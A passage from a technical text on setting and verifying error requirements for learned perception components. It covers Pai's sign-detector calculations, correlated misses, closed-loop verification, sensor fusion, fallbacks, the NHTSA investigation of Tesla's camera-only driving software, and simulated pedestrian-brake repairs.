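where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i images the network misses. For seven misses and a miss rate of 0.1, this gives 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵ = 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. Eight or more misses add another 0.3 × 10⁻⁵, for a total of 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the budget. The failure probability reaches 2 × 10⁻⁴ at a miss rate of about 0.124. Pai requires 0.1, which leaves a margin.

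So the network needs a recall of only 90% per image. If the crew's alert depended on a single image, the same network would fail one time in ten, which is 500 times the budget, and meeting the budget would require a recall of 99.98%. The counting code allows the lower recall because one miss no longer matters, and seven misses in twelve are very unlikely if the misses are independent.

The choice of formula also matters. Pai reports that Dmitriev and colleagues used a Poisson distribution, an approximation for rare events, and allowed a miss rate of 0.19 when five detections were required. The binomial formula gives that design a failure probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴, twice the budget.

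Pai also sets a "tolerable miss ratio" of 0.187 for each group of twelve images, which is the expected share of misses plus one standard deviation, so a group can have at most two misses. A network with a miss rate of exactly 0.1 would still miss three or more images in about 11% of groups, so the ratio can serve as a warning sign but hardly as a limit that every group must meet.

### How many test images

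Testers can only estimate the miss rate from a sample. Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average over independent samples is likely to be from the true value:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here n is the number of samples, ε is the largest acceptable error in the estimate, and δ is the permitted probability of a larger error. Pai sets δ to 0.001 and ε to half the margin between the two miss rates, 0.5 × (0.124 − 0.1) = 0.012. The result is 7.601 / 0.000288, which rounds up to 26,393 samples. If the network misses 10% of them, its true miss rate is very probably below 11.2%. At a miss rate of 11.2%, the formula gives a failure probability of about half the budget.

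Hoeffding's inequality makes no assumptions about the distribution, so it may require more data than necessary. Pai mentions the normal approximation as an alternative, which would need about 6,800 samples here. Both methods require independent and representative samples. Twelve images of one sign from one approach are nearly equivalent to one sample. If testers took a single image per approach, collecting 26,393 samples would take about 13,000 flights.

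### What if the misses come together?

Pai admits that the images are not independent. Successive images show the same sign in the same light a tenth of a second apart, so a network that misses the sign once will probably miss it again.

Pai defends the formula on two grounds. First, it only sets the requirements, and testers must still check the finished component on real, correlated images. Second, any component's behaviour lies between always right and always wrong, as do random misses. Pai therefore considers requirements based on random misses a tolerable worst case, and concludes that a component verified to meet them will also meet the budget.

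The first ground is sound if testers check whole approaches. The second does not work for the requirement on single images, because two networks can have the same miss rate while one spreads its misses evenly and the other concentrates them on a few approaches. Suppose, in an example that is not Pai's, that low sun behind the sign raises the miss rate to 0.5 on 2% of approaches, and that misses within each approach are still independent. To keep the average at 0.1, the miss rate on the other 98% must be 0.0918.

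With low sun, the network misses seven or more images with a probability of 0.387. On the other approaches, the probability is 2.9 × 10⁻⁵. The total is

0.02 × 0.387 + 0.98 × 0.000029 ≈ 0.0078

This is 39 times the budget, and more than 99% of it comes from low sun. The network has still met its requirement of a 0.1 miss rate exactly. The same calculation for other counting rules shows which changes would help:

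| Images | Detections required | Failure probability, all misses independent | Failure probability, low sun on 2% of approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 12 | 2 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 12 | 5 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0039 |
| 12 | 6 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0078 |
| 12 | 7 | 5.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.013 |
| 24 | 12 | 8.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.0084 |

In theory, doubling the number of images the camera takes makes the device almost 600 times safer. In low sun, it makes the device slightly less safe, because taking more images of a sign that the network detects poorly only makes it more certain that about half of them will be misses.

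Requiring just two detections would bring the device back within its budget but would cause false alerts. If the network wrongly reported a sign in 1% of images without one, and these errors were independent, the crew would get a false alert about every three minutes of taxiing. Pai leaves false detections to future work and acknowledges that omitting them makes the requirements too optimistic.

The low-sun figures are invented, but real errors do occur together. *Towards Causal Physical Error Discovery in Video Analytics Systems* (2024) shows a recorded scene in which the software increasingly undercounts a group of people as they walk into a dark area. The independence assumption is also common. *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems* (2023) assumes that a car's emergency braking system makes independent detections over time, and cites earlier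 work that assumes the same.

### What this means for sensors and the ODD

A second source of information could bring the failure probability back within the budget if it failed on no more than one sign in 39, regardless of the sun. Satellite positioning with an airport map might qualify, but a second camera pointing the same way would not, because the sun would affect both cameras. For an obstacle detector on driverless freight trains, *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) prescribes a statistical test of whether two channels err independently before their error rates are multiplied. Such a test can detect only the dependence present in its data, so data from clear days would not reveal that fog affects both channels.

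The team could instead exclude low sun from the operational design domain (ODD). An aircraft can calculate from the time, its position and its heading whether the sun is low ahead, and notify the crew that the alert is unavailable. On the remaining approaches, the failure probability is well within the budget. Or the team could set a separate target for low sun, as Kuwajima and colleagues do for each of their conditions. If the miss rate is below 0.124 in every condition, and misses within each condition are independent, the device meets the budget in all of them.

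Neither remedy helps with conditions that nobody has thought of. To find those, testers can count failed approaches as well as missed images, but they would need about 15,000 approaches without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure probability per approach is below 2 × 10⁻⁴.

Software that uses the network's answers can also make correlated errors less harmful. *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pre-trained Perception* (2026) studies a hidden event that causes a model to get several features of a scene wrong together, with the average error rates held fixed, as in the low-sun calculation. Software that settled on one interpretation of the scene failed, while software that kept a set of likely interpretations still included the true one. But that set was up to 4.6 times as large as it would have been if the software had accounted for the correlation. A robot can act safely on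 a large set only if some action is safe under every interpretation in it.

### Carrying a confusion matrix through the closed loop

Pai's formula doesn't account for differences between misses or for what the aircraft does between images. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray account for both in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2021). They start from a confusion matrix and build a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present one.

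In their example, a car approaches a stretch of pavement that may have a pedestrian on it. If it does, the car must stop just before that stretch. At each step, the model labels what is there. The controller prepares to stop if the label is "pedestrian", slows to a crawl if it is any other object, and speeds up if it is "empty". For each position and speed, the researchers look up what the controller would do with each label and weight the result by how often the model gives that label. A program called a model checker then adds up the probabilities of all the sequences in which the car does what it should.

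In their illustrative matrix, the model labels a pedestrian correctly 10 times out of 15, as another object twice and as empty pavement three times. A car that starts at top speed has just enough room to stop. It must slow down at each of the first nine steps, for which either "pedestrian" or "object" will do, and it needs the correct label at the last. The probability is (12/15)⁹ × 10/15, or about 0.09. (The article prints 0.895, which is a slip.)

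If the model instead labelled all five of the pedestrians it missed out of 15 as "object", recall would still be 67%, but the car would stop with a probability of 0.67. A target for recall alone can't distinguish these two models. Badithela and colleagues also found that higher recall made the car more likely to stop for a pedestrian but more likely to stop for nothing, so neither recall nor precision (the share of reported pedestrians that are real) should be maximised alone.

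This method works in the opposite direction from Pai's, starting with a model's errors and ending with a risk for the system. A team that wants a target for the model therefore has to try different matrices until the risk is acceptable. The example also assumes that anything on the pavement stays still and that each label is independent of the last.

In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues applied the idea to an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. Its network, TaxiNet, uses a picture to estimate how far the aircraft is from the line and at what angle it points. The researchers sorted these estimates into a few classes and computed the confusion matrices from 11,108 images. For example, when the aircraft was pointing straight ahead, the network classified its direction correctly 67.5%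 of the time. They then used the matrices and a simple model of the aircraft's movement to calculate the probability that the aircraft would leave the taxiway or turn too far.

They also added a run-time check that rejects an image if the network's internal values match a pattern typical of errors. About 82% of the images passed, and among these the share of correct angles rose from 70% to 76%. The calculated risk also fell, but the calculation assumes that the images are independent and representative and that conditions don't change. The researchers could calculate confidence intervals for only four steps of movement before the computation became too slow.

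Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, then divided the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. The network estimated the angle correctly in 91% of the bright images and 54% of the dark ones. For an aircraft that very probably starts on the line and pointing straight, they calculated the worst-case probability of straying too far over 40 steps:

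| Light | Worst-case probability of error |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark throughout | 0.551 |
| One matrix for all the images | 0.307 |

The single matrix overstates the risk in good light tenfold and understates the risk in the dark by almost half. Using it means assuming that the light can change at random at every step, which is the same mistake as assuming that low sun can affect one image and not the next. These results come from a coarse model of an experimental system, so they are weak evidence of how a finished product would perform.

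Watson and colleagues also give a bound for when the order of conditions isn't known in advance. If the probability of error is at most ε in every stretch of operation, and each stretch leaves the aircraft fit to start the next, the probability of any error over k stretches is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. With an ε of 0.01 and 100 stretches, the bound is 63%, so it is informative about long operations only if ε is tiny.

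### Contracts that bound the error

A perception contract sets limits on the perception component's outputs rather than using probabilities. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) defines it as a map from each true state of the system to a set of permitted outputs. The set must contain everything the component outputs in that state, under the stated conditions. It must also be small enough that the system stays within a set of safe states whichever permitted output the controller receives.

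A made-up lane-keeping system shows how engineers can derive such a limit. The car must stay within 0.8 m of the centre of its lane. At each step, the controller moves it back by half the offset the camera reports, and a gust of wind can push it by up to 0.1 m. If the car is 0.8 m off centre and the camera's error is at most E, the new offset is at most 0.4 + E/2 + 0.1. This is within 0.8 m as long as E is no more than 0.6 m.

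The contract therefore requires the reported offset to be within 0.6 m of the true one. Unlike Pai's miss rate, this limit gives the same protection even if all the errors occur together. The camera could be wrong by 0.6 m in the same direction for an hour, and the car would still stay in its lane.

It is hard to show that the component keeps to its contract. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* reports that researchers have built such contracts from data for lane keeping and automated landing, and have used them to prove that a car stays in its lane. The proof assumes that the component keeps to the contract, but data can't rule out a larger error on an unrecorded road. Watson and colleagues add that the method can't quantify the risk if a component breaks its contract. An error of 0.7 m on one image in a million may be harmless, but engineers can't tell from the contract. The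 method also suits Pai's sign detector poorly, since a missed sign has no size that engineers could limit.

*Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) reverses the map, starting from the component's output and giving a limit on its error. The controller can use this limit while the system is running. For instance, a robot could keep further away from an obstacle when the limit is large.

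### When no target can be derived

All three methods depend on knowing what happens to the model's output. An end-to-end driving network may have no separate detection step whose miss rate an engineer could limit. A general-purpose language model has no failure budget until somebody builds it into a particular product. Even then, the team has to define a wrong answer and have some idea of how often a wrong answer does harm.

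Whether a component's error causes harm can also depend on people. In the hospital alert system, the harm from a missed alert depends on whether a nurse notices the patient anyway. The hospital could measure how often nurses do, but that rate may change once they come to rely on the alerts, and a target based on the old rate would then be wrong.

Sometimes the derivation shows that no target for perception would be enough. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) models a self-driving car in which the software that chooses the car's actions can fail even when perception is correct. In one setting, this software fails with a probability of 10⁻⁵ after a correct and timely detection and 10⁻³ after a perception failure. If perception fails on one hazard in 1,000, the total failure probability is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hazard, and perfect perception would lower it only to 1.0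 × 10⁻⁵. The researchers chose these values rather than measuring them. But if the values were right and the limit were 10⁻⁶, better perception alone could not meet it, and the team would have to improve the driving software or add another safeguard.

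## Designing the sensing and the fallbacks for a component that will make errors

Pai could accept a network that misses one image in ten because ordinary code counted detections across twelve images before deciding. Counting detections is one of several ways to make up for a model's errors. Engineers can change the stages before the model to give it better pictures, and the stages after it to limit the harm from wrong outputs.

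### Where errors enter

Fog, a dirty lens or bad training labels can each cause the system to miss a pedestrian, and each needs a different repair. The table below traces the pedestrian brake's image from the incoming light to the controller. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) lists most of the lens and sensor faults in the table.

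| Link | What can go wrong | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Darkness, fog, rain, smoke or dust; a distant or hidden pedestrian | A person looking at the picture can't find him either |
| Lens | Scratches, dirt, a knock that shifts the camera, distortion by the windscreen | Blurred patches that stay put from frame to frame, or objects in slightly wrong positions |
| Sensor | Glare, extreme temperatures, ageing electronics, unstable power | White or black areas without detail, speckle, missing frames |
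| Pre-processing | Shrinking or brightness correction removes detail | He is clear in the raw picture but not in the one the model receives |
| Model | Gaps in the training data, wrong labels, reliance on the background | He is clear in the model's picture, but the model reports nothing or the wrong thing |
| Confirmation over time | Misses in a row, dropped frames | Single detections appear, but never enough of them to confirm |
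| Controller | A high threshold, a built-in delay, a cap on braking | The system confirms him and brakes late or not at all |

Engineers can trace an error to the stage where it began only if the system has saved the raw image, the processed image and the model's output. The NTSB used logs of this kind to establish that the Tempe failure began after the sensing stage.

Pre-processing can remove detail the model needs, even when it works as intended. Suppose the camera's picture is 1,920 pixels wide and covers an angle of 60 degrees. A child 1.1 m tall and 40 m away is then about 46 pixels high. If the software shrinks the picture to 640 pixels wide so the model runs faster, the child is 15 pixels high, and an adult at the same distance is 24.

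People can also cause errors deliberately, for instance by putting stickers on a road sign. The National Academies committee reports that researchers had not achieved much more than 70% accuracy on RobustBench, a standard test of resistance to manipulated images.

### Errors that more data can reduce

Some errors occur because the training data held too few examples of a situation. The committee calls the resulting uncertainty epistemic, and more data reduces it. When the input lacks the information needed to determine the answer, the uncertainty is aleatoric, and more pictures from the same camera will not remove it.

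A learning curve helps to show whether errors come from too little training data or from the pictures themselves. If accuracy is still rising as data is added, more data should help. Engineers can also train several models separately and compare their scores on the same picture. If the models disagree, a lack of data is the likely cause. If they all give a score near 0.5, the problem is more likely in the picture.

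The committee wants engineers to find each source of aleatoric uncertainty. One source is careless labelling, which better instructions for annotators can reduce. A better sensor may reduce noise in the picture. Detecting the 15-pixel child requires a longer lens or a model that takes a larger picture. A camera mounted higher can see over parked cars. No camera on the car can see round a corner, so the remaining option there is to drive more slowly.

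A gap in the data can also appear without any change in the surroundings. The National Academies report describes a robot whose success at grasping objects fell drastically after changes in the scene or in the shape of its gripper. An engineer who replaces a camera or moves it 20 cm therefore has to treat the model as untested until somebody has tested it on the new images.

### Requirements for a degraded camera

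A car's camera will get dirty, scratched and old over years of use. Shahbeigi and colleagues propose a way to specify how much of this degradation the car's perception system must tolerate.

They start from an existing list of 30 causes of degradation in five groups: manufacturing differences, ageing, use, surroundings, and interactions with the rest of the vehicle. Sensor and safety experts keep the causes that change the brightness or position of pixels, give each one a few possible states, and note which causes tend to occur together. A scratch on the lens, for example, can be absent, low or high.

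The team then combines the states within each group into a grid. The "use" group contains a shifted camera, impacts, contaminants, obstructions, scratches and vehicle settings, which give 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 144 combinations. The team removes those that don't make sense, leaving 108.

Finally, each row of the grid becomes part of a requirement. In the worked example, when the car is 50 m from a crossing, the detector must identify the pedestrians on or near the crossing, in their correct positions, under the conditions in row 1, where nothing is wrong with the camera. In row 3 the lens is slightly scratched, and the team has to decide whether the same requirement applies.

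The grids let an assessor see which conditions a requirement covers and which rows nobody has dealt with. But the five grids have 252 rows in total, and a real camera can be scratched, old and cold at once. Combining all five groups gives about 80 million situations. The researchers leave choosing the most important ones to future work.

The example is also circular. It defines a "low" scratch as one that perception can tolerate and a "high" scratch as one that impairs detection, so the system meets a requirement to work with low scratches by definition and can't meet one to work with high scratches. A team should define the states by something it can measure without the model, such as the share of the lens that is scratched.

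The method also leaves out causes that only slow the camera down or make it drop frames, because these don't change what is in a picture. That is reasonable for a model that processes one picture at a time, but not for the whole system. Pai's sign detector has time for twelve images and needs six detections. If the camera delivered only six images in that time, the network would have to detect the sign in all of them, and with a miss rate of 0.1 it would do so only 53% of the time.

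Shahbeigi and colleagues present their work as a position paper. The expert advice in it is an illustration, and they ran no experiments, so it is unknown whether requirements of this form lead to safer detectors.

### Several sensors

Engineers can add other sensors and combine their data, which is called sensor fusion, instead of perfecting one camera. The software can merge the raw data before a model processes it, or run a separate model on each sensor's data and merge the outputs.

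If the sensors report separately, the team has to choose a rule for combining them. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 1% of pedestrians, independently of each other. If the car brakes when either sensor reports someone, it misses only one pedestrian in 10,000, but it also brakes for every false report from either sensor. If it brakes only when both agree, it has far fewer false alarms but misses about 2% of pedestrians, twice as many as either sensor alone.

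The figure of one in 10,000 holds only if the two sensors fail independently. Fog scatters the light that both use. If 1% of approaches have fog in which each sensor misses half the pedestrians, and each still misses 1% overall, then both miss about one pedestrian in 400, which is 25 times as often. Pai's twelve images failed in low sun for the same reason. If the second sensor is instead a radar that misses 1% in any weather, the rate returns to one in 10,000, because radar waves pass through fog with little loss. Radar has other weaknesses, including a coarse picture of an object's shape, but fog rarely causes them.

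Fog is only one possible shared cause. Two cameras behind the same windscreen share its distortion and its dirt. Different kinds of sensors may share a power supply, and all of them usually share the software that merges their data. In Tempe, radar and lidar both detected the woman, but this made no difference because a single program interpreted the results. Before claiming the benefit of redundancy, a team should therefore list what the channels have in common, from the sensors to the brakes.

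### Acting on a doubtful detection

When sensing is imperfect, the National Academies committee wants the system to allow for uncertainty in how it acts, whereas traditional safety engineering tries to remove uncertainty. If a car can't identify an object 100 m ahead, it should slow down and move closer, which may make the object recognisable. At night it could also turn up its headlights. If the object is of an unknown type and looks able to move, the car should keep well away from it.

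For this the controller needs to know how doubtful a detection is. A simple rule is to brake when

p × H > (1 − p) × h

where p is the probability that a pedestrian is there, H is the harm of not braking for a real one, and h is the harm of braking for nothing. If H is 100 times h, the car should brake at any probability above about 1%. Gentle braking does less harm than an emergency stop when nobody is there, so it is justified at a lower probability. (The rule ignores the option of waiting for another frame, which costs little when the object is far away and a lot when it is close.)

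The rule works only if p is a real probability. If a detector gives a score of 0.3, it may not be true that 30% of detections with that score are correct. Calibration adjusts the scores to match how often the detections are correct. It also applies to outputs other than labels. If a component predicts a set of places where a pedestrian may be heading and gives that set a probability of 99%, the true destination must be in the set 99% of the time.

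The committee says that calibration needs comparatively little data, but that the data must resemble the conditions of use as closely as possible. Otherwise, an average can mislead. Suppose detections with a score of 0.9 are correct 95% of the time in clear air and 45% of the time in fog, and one in ten of them occurs in fog. Overall, they are correct 90% of the time, so the detector is perfectly calibrated on average but badly overconfident in fog. A team can calibrate separately for each condition if the car can detect which condition it is in.

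### Detectors for unfamiliar objects and conditions

The National Academies committee wants two further kinds of detector. A novelty detector raises an alarm when an input is too unlike the training data for the model to handle. An ODD detector raises an alarm when the car leaves its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it was designed to drive in. For a car limited to freeways, daytime and good weather, the ODD detector might combine satellite positioning with a camera that measures the light and detects fog or rain.

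Novelty detectors compare the network's internal representation of a new object with those of familiar ones. They can miss objects that are novel in ways the network never learned to represent, because networks learn only the features that their training task requires. For example, a network might learn to separate cars from pedestrians purely by their proportions. A horse-drawn carriage is roughly as wide and as high as a car, so the network would represent it much like a car and the detector would raise no alarm. Training on more varied data helps, but nobody can guarantee that the data vary in every way that will matter.

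To train a detector for departures from a car's operational design domain (ODD), engineers collect examples of all the ways the car could leave it. They then choose a threshold that catches nearly all departures without too many false alarms. This can be difficult even with a good detector. If a car spends 1% of its time in thick fog, and its detector recognises 99% of the fog but also raises an alarm in 1% of clear conditions, half of all its alarms are false. Raising the threshold makes the car more pleasant to use because there are fewer false alarms, but it also leaves more fog undetected.

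These detectors also make errors, and their error rates are hard to establish. Testers can remove all the scooters from the training data, for example, and see whether the detector flags them as novel. They can also vary how many kinds of novelty they use in training, plot the results and extrapolate the curve. But the estimate holds only if the novelties they thought of are representative of those to come, and the National Academies committee warns that nobody can check this before deployment. The same problem applies to conditions outside the ODD, although the committee considers these easier to cover if independent teams collect the test data.

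The detector may also depend on the sensor it is supposed to check. For example, a camera that can't detect a lorry through dust may not detect the dust well either.

### The investigation of Tesla's cameras

A large investigation in the United States centres on this problem. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes while a driver is supposed to watch. Until mid-2021, Tesla's cars used cameras and radar. Tesla then began switching to cameras alone and added software to detect when poor visibility had degraded them and warn the driver.

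The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD driving software in October 2024 after four reported crashes. By March 2026, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), investigators had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes they had reviewed, the software either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare or airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of these FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

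The fatal crash happened in November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA in June 2024 and began developing an update to the detection software the next day. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering every vehicle with the system, an estimated 3,203,754. The defect is still an allegation. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* notes that this stage is often the last before a recall.

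Any assessor of an ODD detector could ask many of the questions in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July. NHTSA asks how far the cameras can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. It asks how long the software takes to recognise poor visibility, and how long it then takes to alert the driver. It also asks how many correct and false alarms the software produced in tests, and at what threshold. Other questions cover what Tesla changed to reduce false alarms, whether the software missed more real cases as a result, and a 2024 update that turned the warning from red to yellow and removed its chime.

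One request is for a description of the poor-visibility conditions that the system can't recognise. If the National Academies committee is right, no developer could give a complete one.

The letter made 24 requests and gave Tesla until 12 August to reply. In October 2026, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the investigation as still under way. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reports that a new version of the software began reaching customers in November, and that Tesla claims it handles safety-critical cases 25 times better. The announcement gives no data for that figure, and the crashes under investigation involved older versions.

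Radar might have prevented the crashes, since it is good at detecting a vehicle ahead in dust or fog. Elon Musk's reason for switching it off, as Jalopnik quotes him, was that the cameras had become so good that radar only added noise. Using both does create a difficulty, because the fusion software has to choose which sensor to rely on when they disagree, and a wrong choice can make the car brake unnecessarily. Jalopnik goes too far in saying that dust and fog hardly affect lidar, since lidar works with light.

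The nine crashes can't settle the question because they are reported without the distances driven, so nobody can work out a crash rate. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly. In its letter, NHTSA asks for material that could provide a proper comparison: monthly mileage, Tesla's tests in poor visibility from before and after the change, and everything related to an internal document called "Radar Saves Us".

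### A simple fallback

An alarm is useful only if it leads to a safe response. For a car, the fallback might be to slow down, stop at the roadside or hand over to the driver, who may not be watching.

A good fallback is simple enough to test thoroughly and doesn't depend on the component that has just failed. It must also start early enough to work. An alert immediately before a crash can't help a driver at 100 km/h, because the car covers 28 m every second and a driver who needs two seconds to react travels 56 m before touching the brake.

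Ordinary code can enforce a rule that the car must always be able to stop within the distance at which its sensors still detect people. With a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking of 5 m/s² on a wet road, the speed limit is about 67 km/h for a distance of 40 m, 46 km/h for 20 m and 31 km/h for 10 m. To apply the rule, the car needs an estimate of that distance that doesn't come from the camera alone. If it has radar, it could measure how close other vehicles are when the camera first detects them. On an empty road it can't do this, so it would have to assume a short distance whenever there is reason to expect fog.

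The hospital alert system could fall back on a table of points for pulse, breathing rate and blood pressure, which a nurse can add up by hand. This would detect fewer deteriorating patients than a good model, but it would keep working if the laboratory changed its equipment. Fallbacks usually make extra work for staff or patients. The nurse has to add up the points, and a clinic whose software rejects a blurred image has to ask the patient to come back.

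### Failures and repairs in a simulated brake

Bennaceur and colleagues tried several of these measures on the same system, the simplified pedestrian brake. Their method, REAL (Requirements Engineering for mAchines that Learn - and Fail), is to find failures, group them by what prevents the requirement from being met, and repair them.

To find failures, they wrote a grammar that builds scenarios from a road user, surroundings and a behaviour. An evolutionary search program creates scenarios from it, runs them in the CARLA simulator, and favours those in which the car collides, brakes late or brakes for nothing. The team then discards failures from implausible scenarios or from outside the ODD. The detector was YOLOv5s, the small version of a widely used object detector, which the researchers had trained on COCO, a public collection of photographs. They changed a few conditions at a time:

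| What varied | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Type of pedestrian, clothing, direction and place | 25 | Unreliable detection of adults and children |
| Adult or child | Not stated | The detector was never confident enough about children to trigger braking; adults were mostly fine |
| Distance and crossing direction | 15 for each combination and type of pedestrian | Failures at short distance, including with an adult |
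| Brightness and contrast of clothing | 15 each for adults and children | At least one case of late braking for a brightly dressed adult; children still unreliable |
| 50% fog | 5 each for adults and children | Children missed every time; adults sometimes detected late |

They sorted the failures into three groups: small size, poor contrast or a cluttered background, and fog. Then they tried repairs.

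A larger detector, YOLOv5m, raised the accuracy score from 0.47 to 0.55, a gain of 17%. (The score, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more objects, places boxes accurately and makes fewer false reports.) The time per picture rose by 28%, from 5.62 to 7.22 milliseconds. At short distances the car still braked too late, which the researchers attribute to the slower processing. That is hard to believe, because a car at 50 km/h travels only 2 cm in the additional 1.6 milliseconds. The smaller detector had also failed at short distances, so there may be another cause. Slower processing does matter on slower hardware. If a detector needs 100 milliseconds per picture, a 28% increase means the car travels about 40 cm further at the same speed before the picture is processed.

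The researchers trained the small detector further on 1,000 labelled examples of children. In the scenarios that had always ended in a collision, this eliminated collisions in normal weather and raised the rate of successful braking in 50% fog from 0% to 100%. The camera had not changed, so its images must already have contained enough information, and the errors were ones that more data could reduce. But the new examples came from a dataset made with CARLA, the simulator used for the tests, so the result is weak evidence about real children in real fog. If the fog test again had only five runs for each type of pedestrian, five successes would also be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 45%.

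Training on about 45 hand-labelled failures, with the rest of the original 50 set aside for checking, raised the detector's confidence by less than 5%. The failures with children and fog remained. The two sets of examples differed in more than size, so we can't tell from the comparison how many would have been enough.

The researchers kept the same detector and changed the controller. The car began braking gently at 30% confidence, braked harder as confidence rose, and braked fully above 85%. Collisions with children fell from 100% to 8% (2 of 25 runs), and the car stopped every time for the adults whose clothing had caused trouble.

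The stopping distances from the first section help explain why this works. A car at 50 km/h that reacts to a child 20 m away has 15.8 m left when the brakes act. It can brake at half strength for the first 7 m and still stop in time, provided that confidence has by then risen enough for full braking because the child is nearer and larger in the picture. A controller with a single high threshold would not have braked over those 7 m.

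With 25 runs, the true collision rate could be between about 1% and 26%. Bennaceur and colleagues don't report how often the graded controller braked unnecessarily. They do report more unnecessary braking after an earlier change of model and thresholds, and a low trigger is likely to have the same effect.

Finally, the researchers changed the requirements to specify limits on visibility, thresholds for processing time and confidence, and the braking the car guarantees at each level of confidence. These changes made the claims about the brake more exact, but didn't by themselves prevent any collision.

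They acknowledge the work's limits. It covers one learned component in a simulator, under a handful of conditions, without dogs, cyclists or people who fall over. They sorted the failures by hand. No driver, customer or practising engineer took part, although the method is supposed to start from what such people need. They did not compare REAL with another way of working, so the experiments give more evidence about the repairs than about the method that led to them.

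### Choosing a repair

| Repair | When it fits | What it can make worse |
|---|---|---|
| Data | A person can find the pedestrian in the model's picture, and accuracy still rises with more examples | Performance in cases that the new examples don't cover |
| Model | Errors occur in all conditions, and there is processing time to spare | Reaction time |
| Sensor, controller or fallback | The picture lacks the information, or the errors must do less harm before a better model is ready | Cost, and needless braking |
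| Requirement or ODD | No affordable sensor can handle the condition, and something can keep the system out of it | Usefulness, and safety if the system enters the condition undetected |

The team should start with the picture the model received. If a person can't find the pedestrian in it, collecting similar pictures will waste time, and the team should examine the car's speed or the parts of the system that feed the model. If a person can find the pedestrian easily, more data is the obvious fix, but collecting it may take months, and a change to the controller can often reach the cars sooner. The National Academies committee treats this as a choice between the cost of more data, which lowers the error rate, and the cost of a more complicated system that copes with a higher one.

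Repairs can also affect each other. A new model may give higher or lower scores than the old one, so a car with the same 30% braking trigger would brake more or less readily than before. Bennaceur and colleagues found that a repair could replace one failure with another, and they can't guarantee that repeated repairs will ever end. The team therefore has to rerun all the earlier scenarios after each change, including those where the car shouldn't brake.

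If an automatic braking system fails to detect children, engineers could first add graded braking, then train the system on pictures of real children, and then use a higher-resolution camera if it still misses the smallest figures. They can't exclude children from the operational design domain (ODD), because nothing can keep children off a street.

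## Designing for the people who use the system and the places they work

No driver took part in the tests of the simulated brake, and every repair was either inside the car or in its documents. Many other systems depend on people to make or choose the input and to decide what to do about the output, and these people change their habits after using the software for a while.

Users and settings can have a large effect on the input alone. MDedge, a medical news service, reports a comparison of American clinics that screen people with diabetes by photographing the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. In primary care, where medical assistants took the pictures, 42.5% were too poor to grade, compared with 14.5% in specialty clinics with trained photographers. The rooms and the patients may also have differed, so training may not explain the whole gap. But a developer who had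 tested a model only on the photographers' pictures would have badly misjudged how it would perform in primary care.

Users also vary in how much they rely on the output. *Automation bias* is the tendency to trust a computer's answer over other evidence, including what the user can see. It can lead a doctor to accept a wrong diagnosis, or to overlook a tumour because the software did not mark it. *“AI will cure cancer” misunderstands both AI and medicine* (2024) cites a review of 74 studies that found this bias in a range of fields, including health care.

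*Alert fatigue* is the opposite problem. People who get many alerts, most of them unimportant, begin to respond slowly or not at all, and so miss real emergencies. This can undo an improvement to the model. Suppose the hospital alert system covers 500 patients, 10 of whom deteriorate in a day. The model flags 8 of them and 40 other patients, and the nurses respond promptly to 90% of alerts, so they reach about 7 of the 10 in time. The team then lowers the threshold. The model now flags 9 of the 10, but also 120 other patients, and the nurses' prompt response rate falls to 70%. They now reach only about 6 in time, so the hospital is less safe even though the model is more sensitive.

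### Google's eye screening in Thailand

Google's own staff wrote the best-known account of a good model in a difficult workplace. Diabetic retinopathy, damage that diabetes causes to the blood vessels of the retina, can lead to blindness if nobody catches it early. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists, and its health ministry wanted to screen 60% of the people with diabetes every year. That is 13,500 patients per specialist, or more than 50 every working day.

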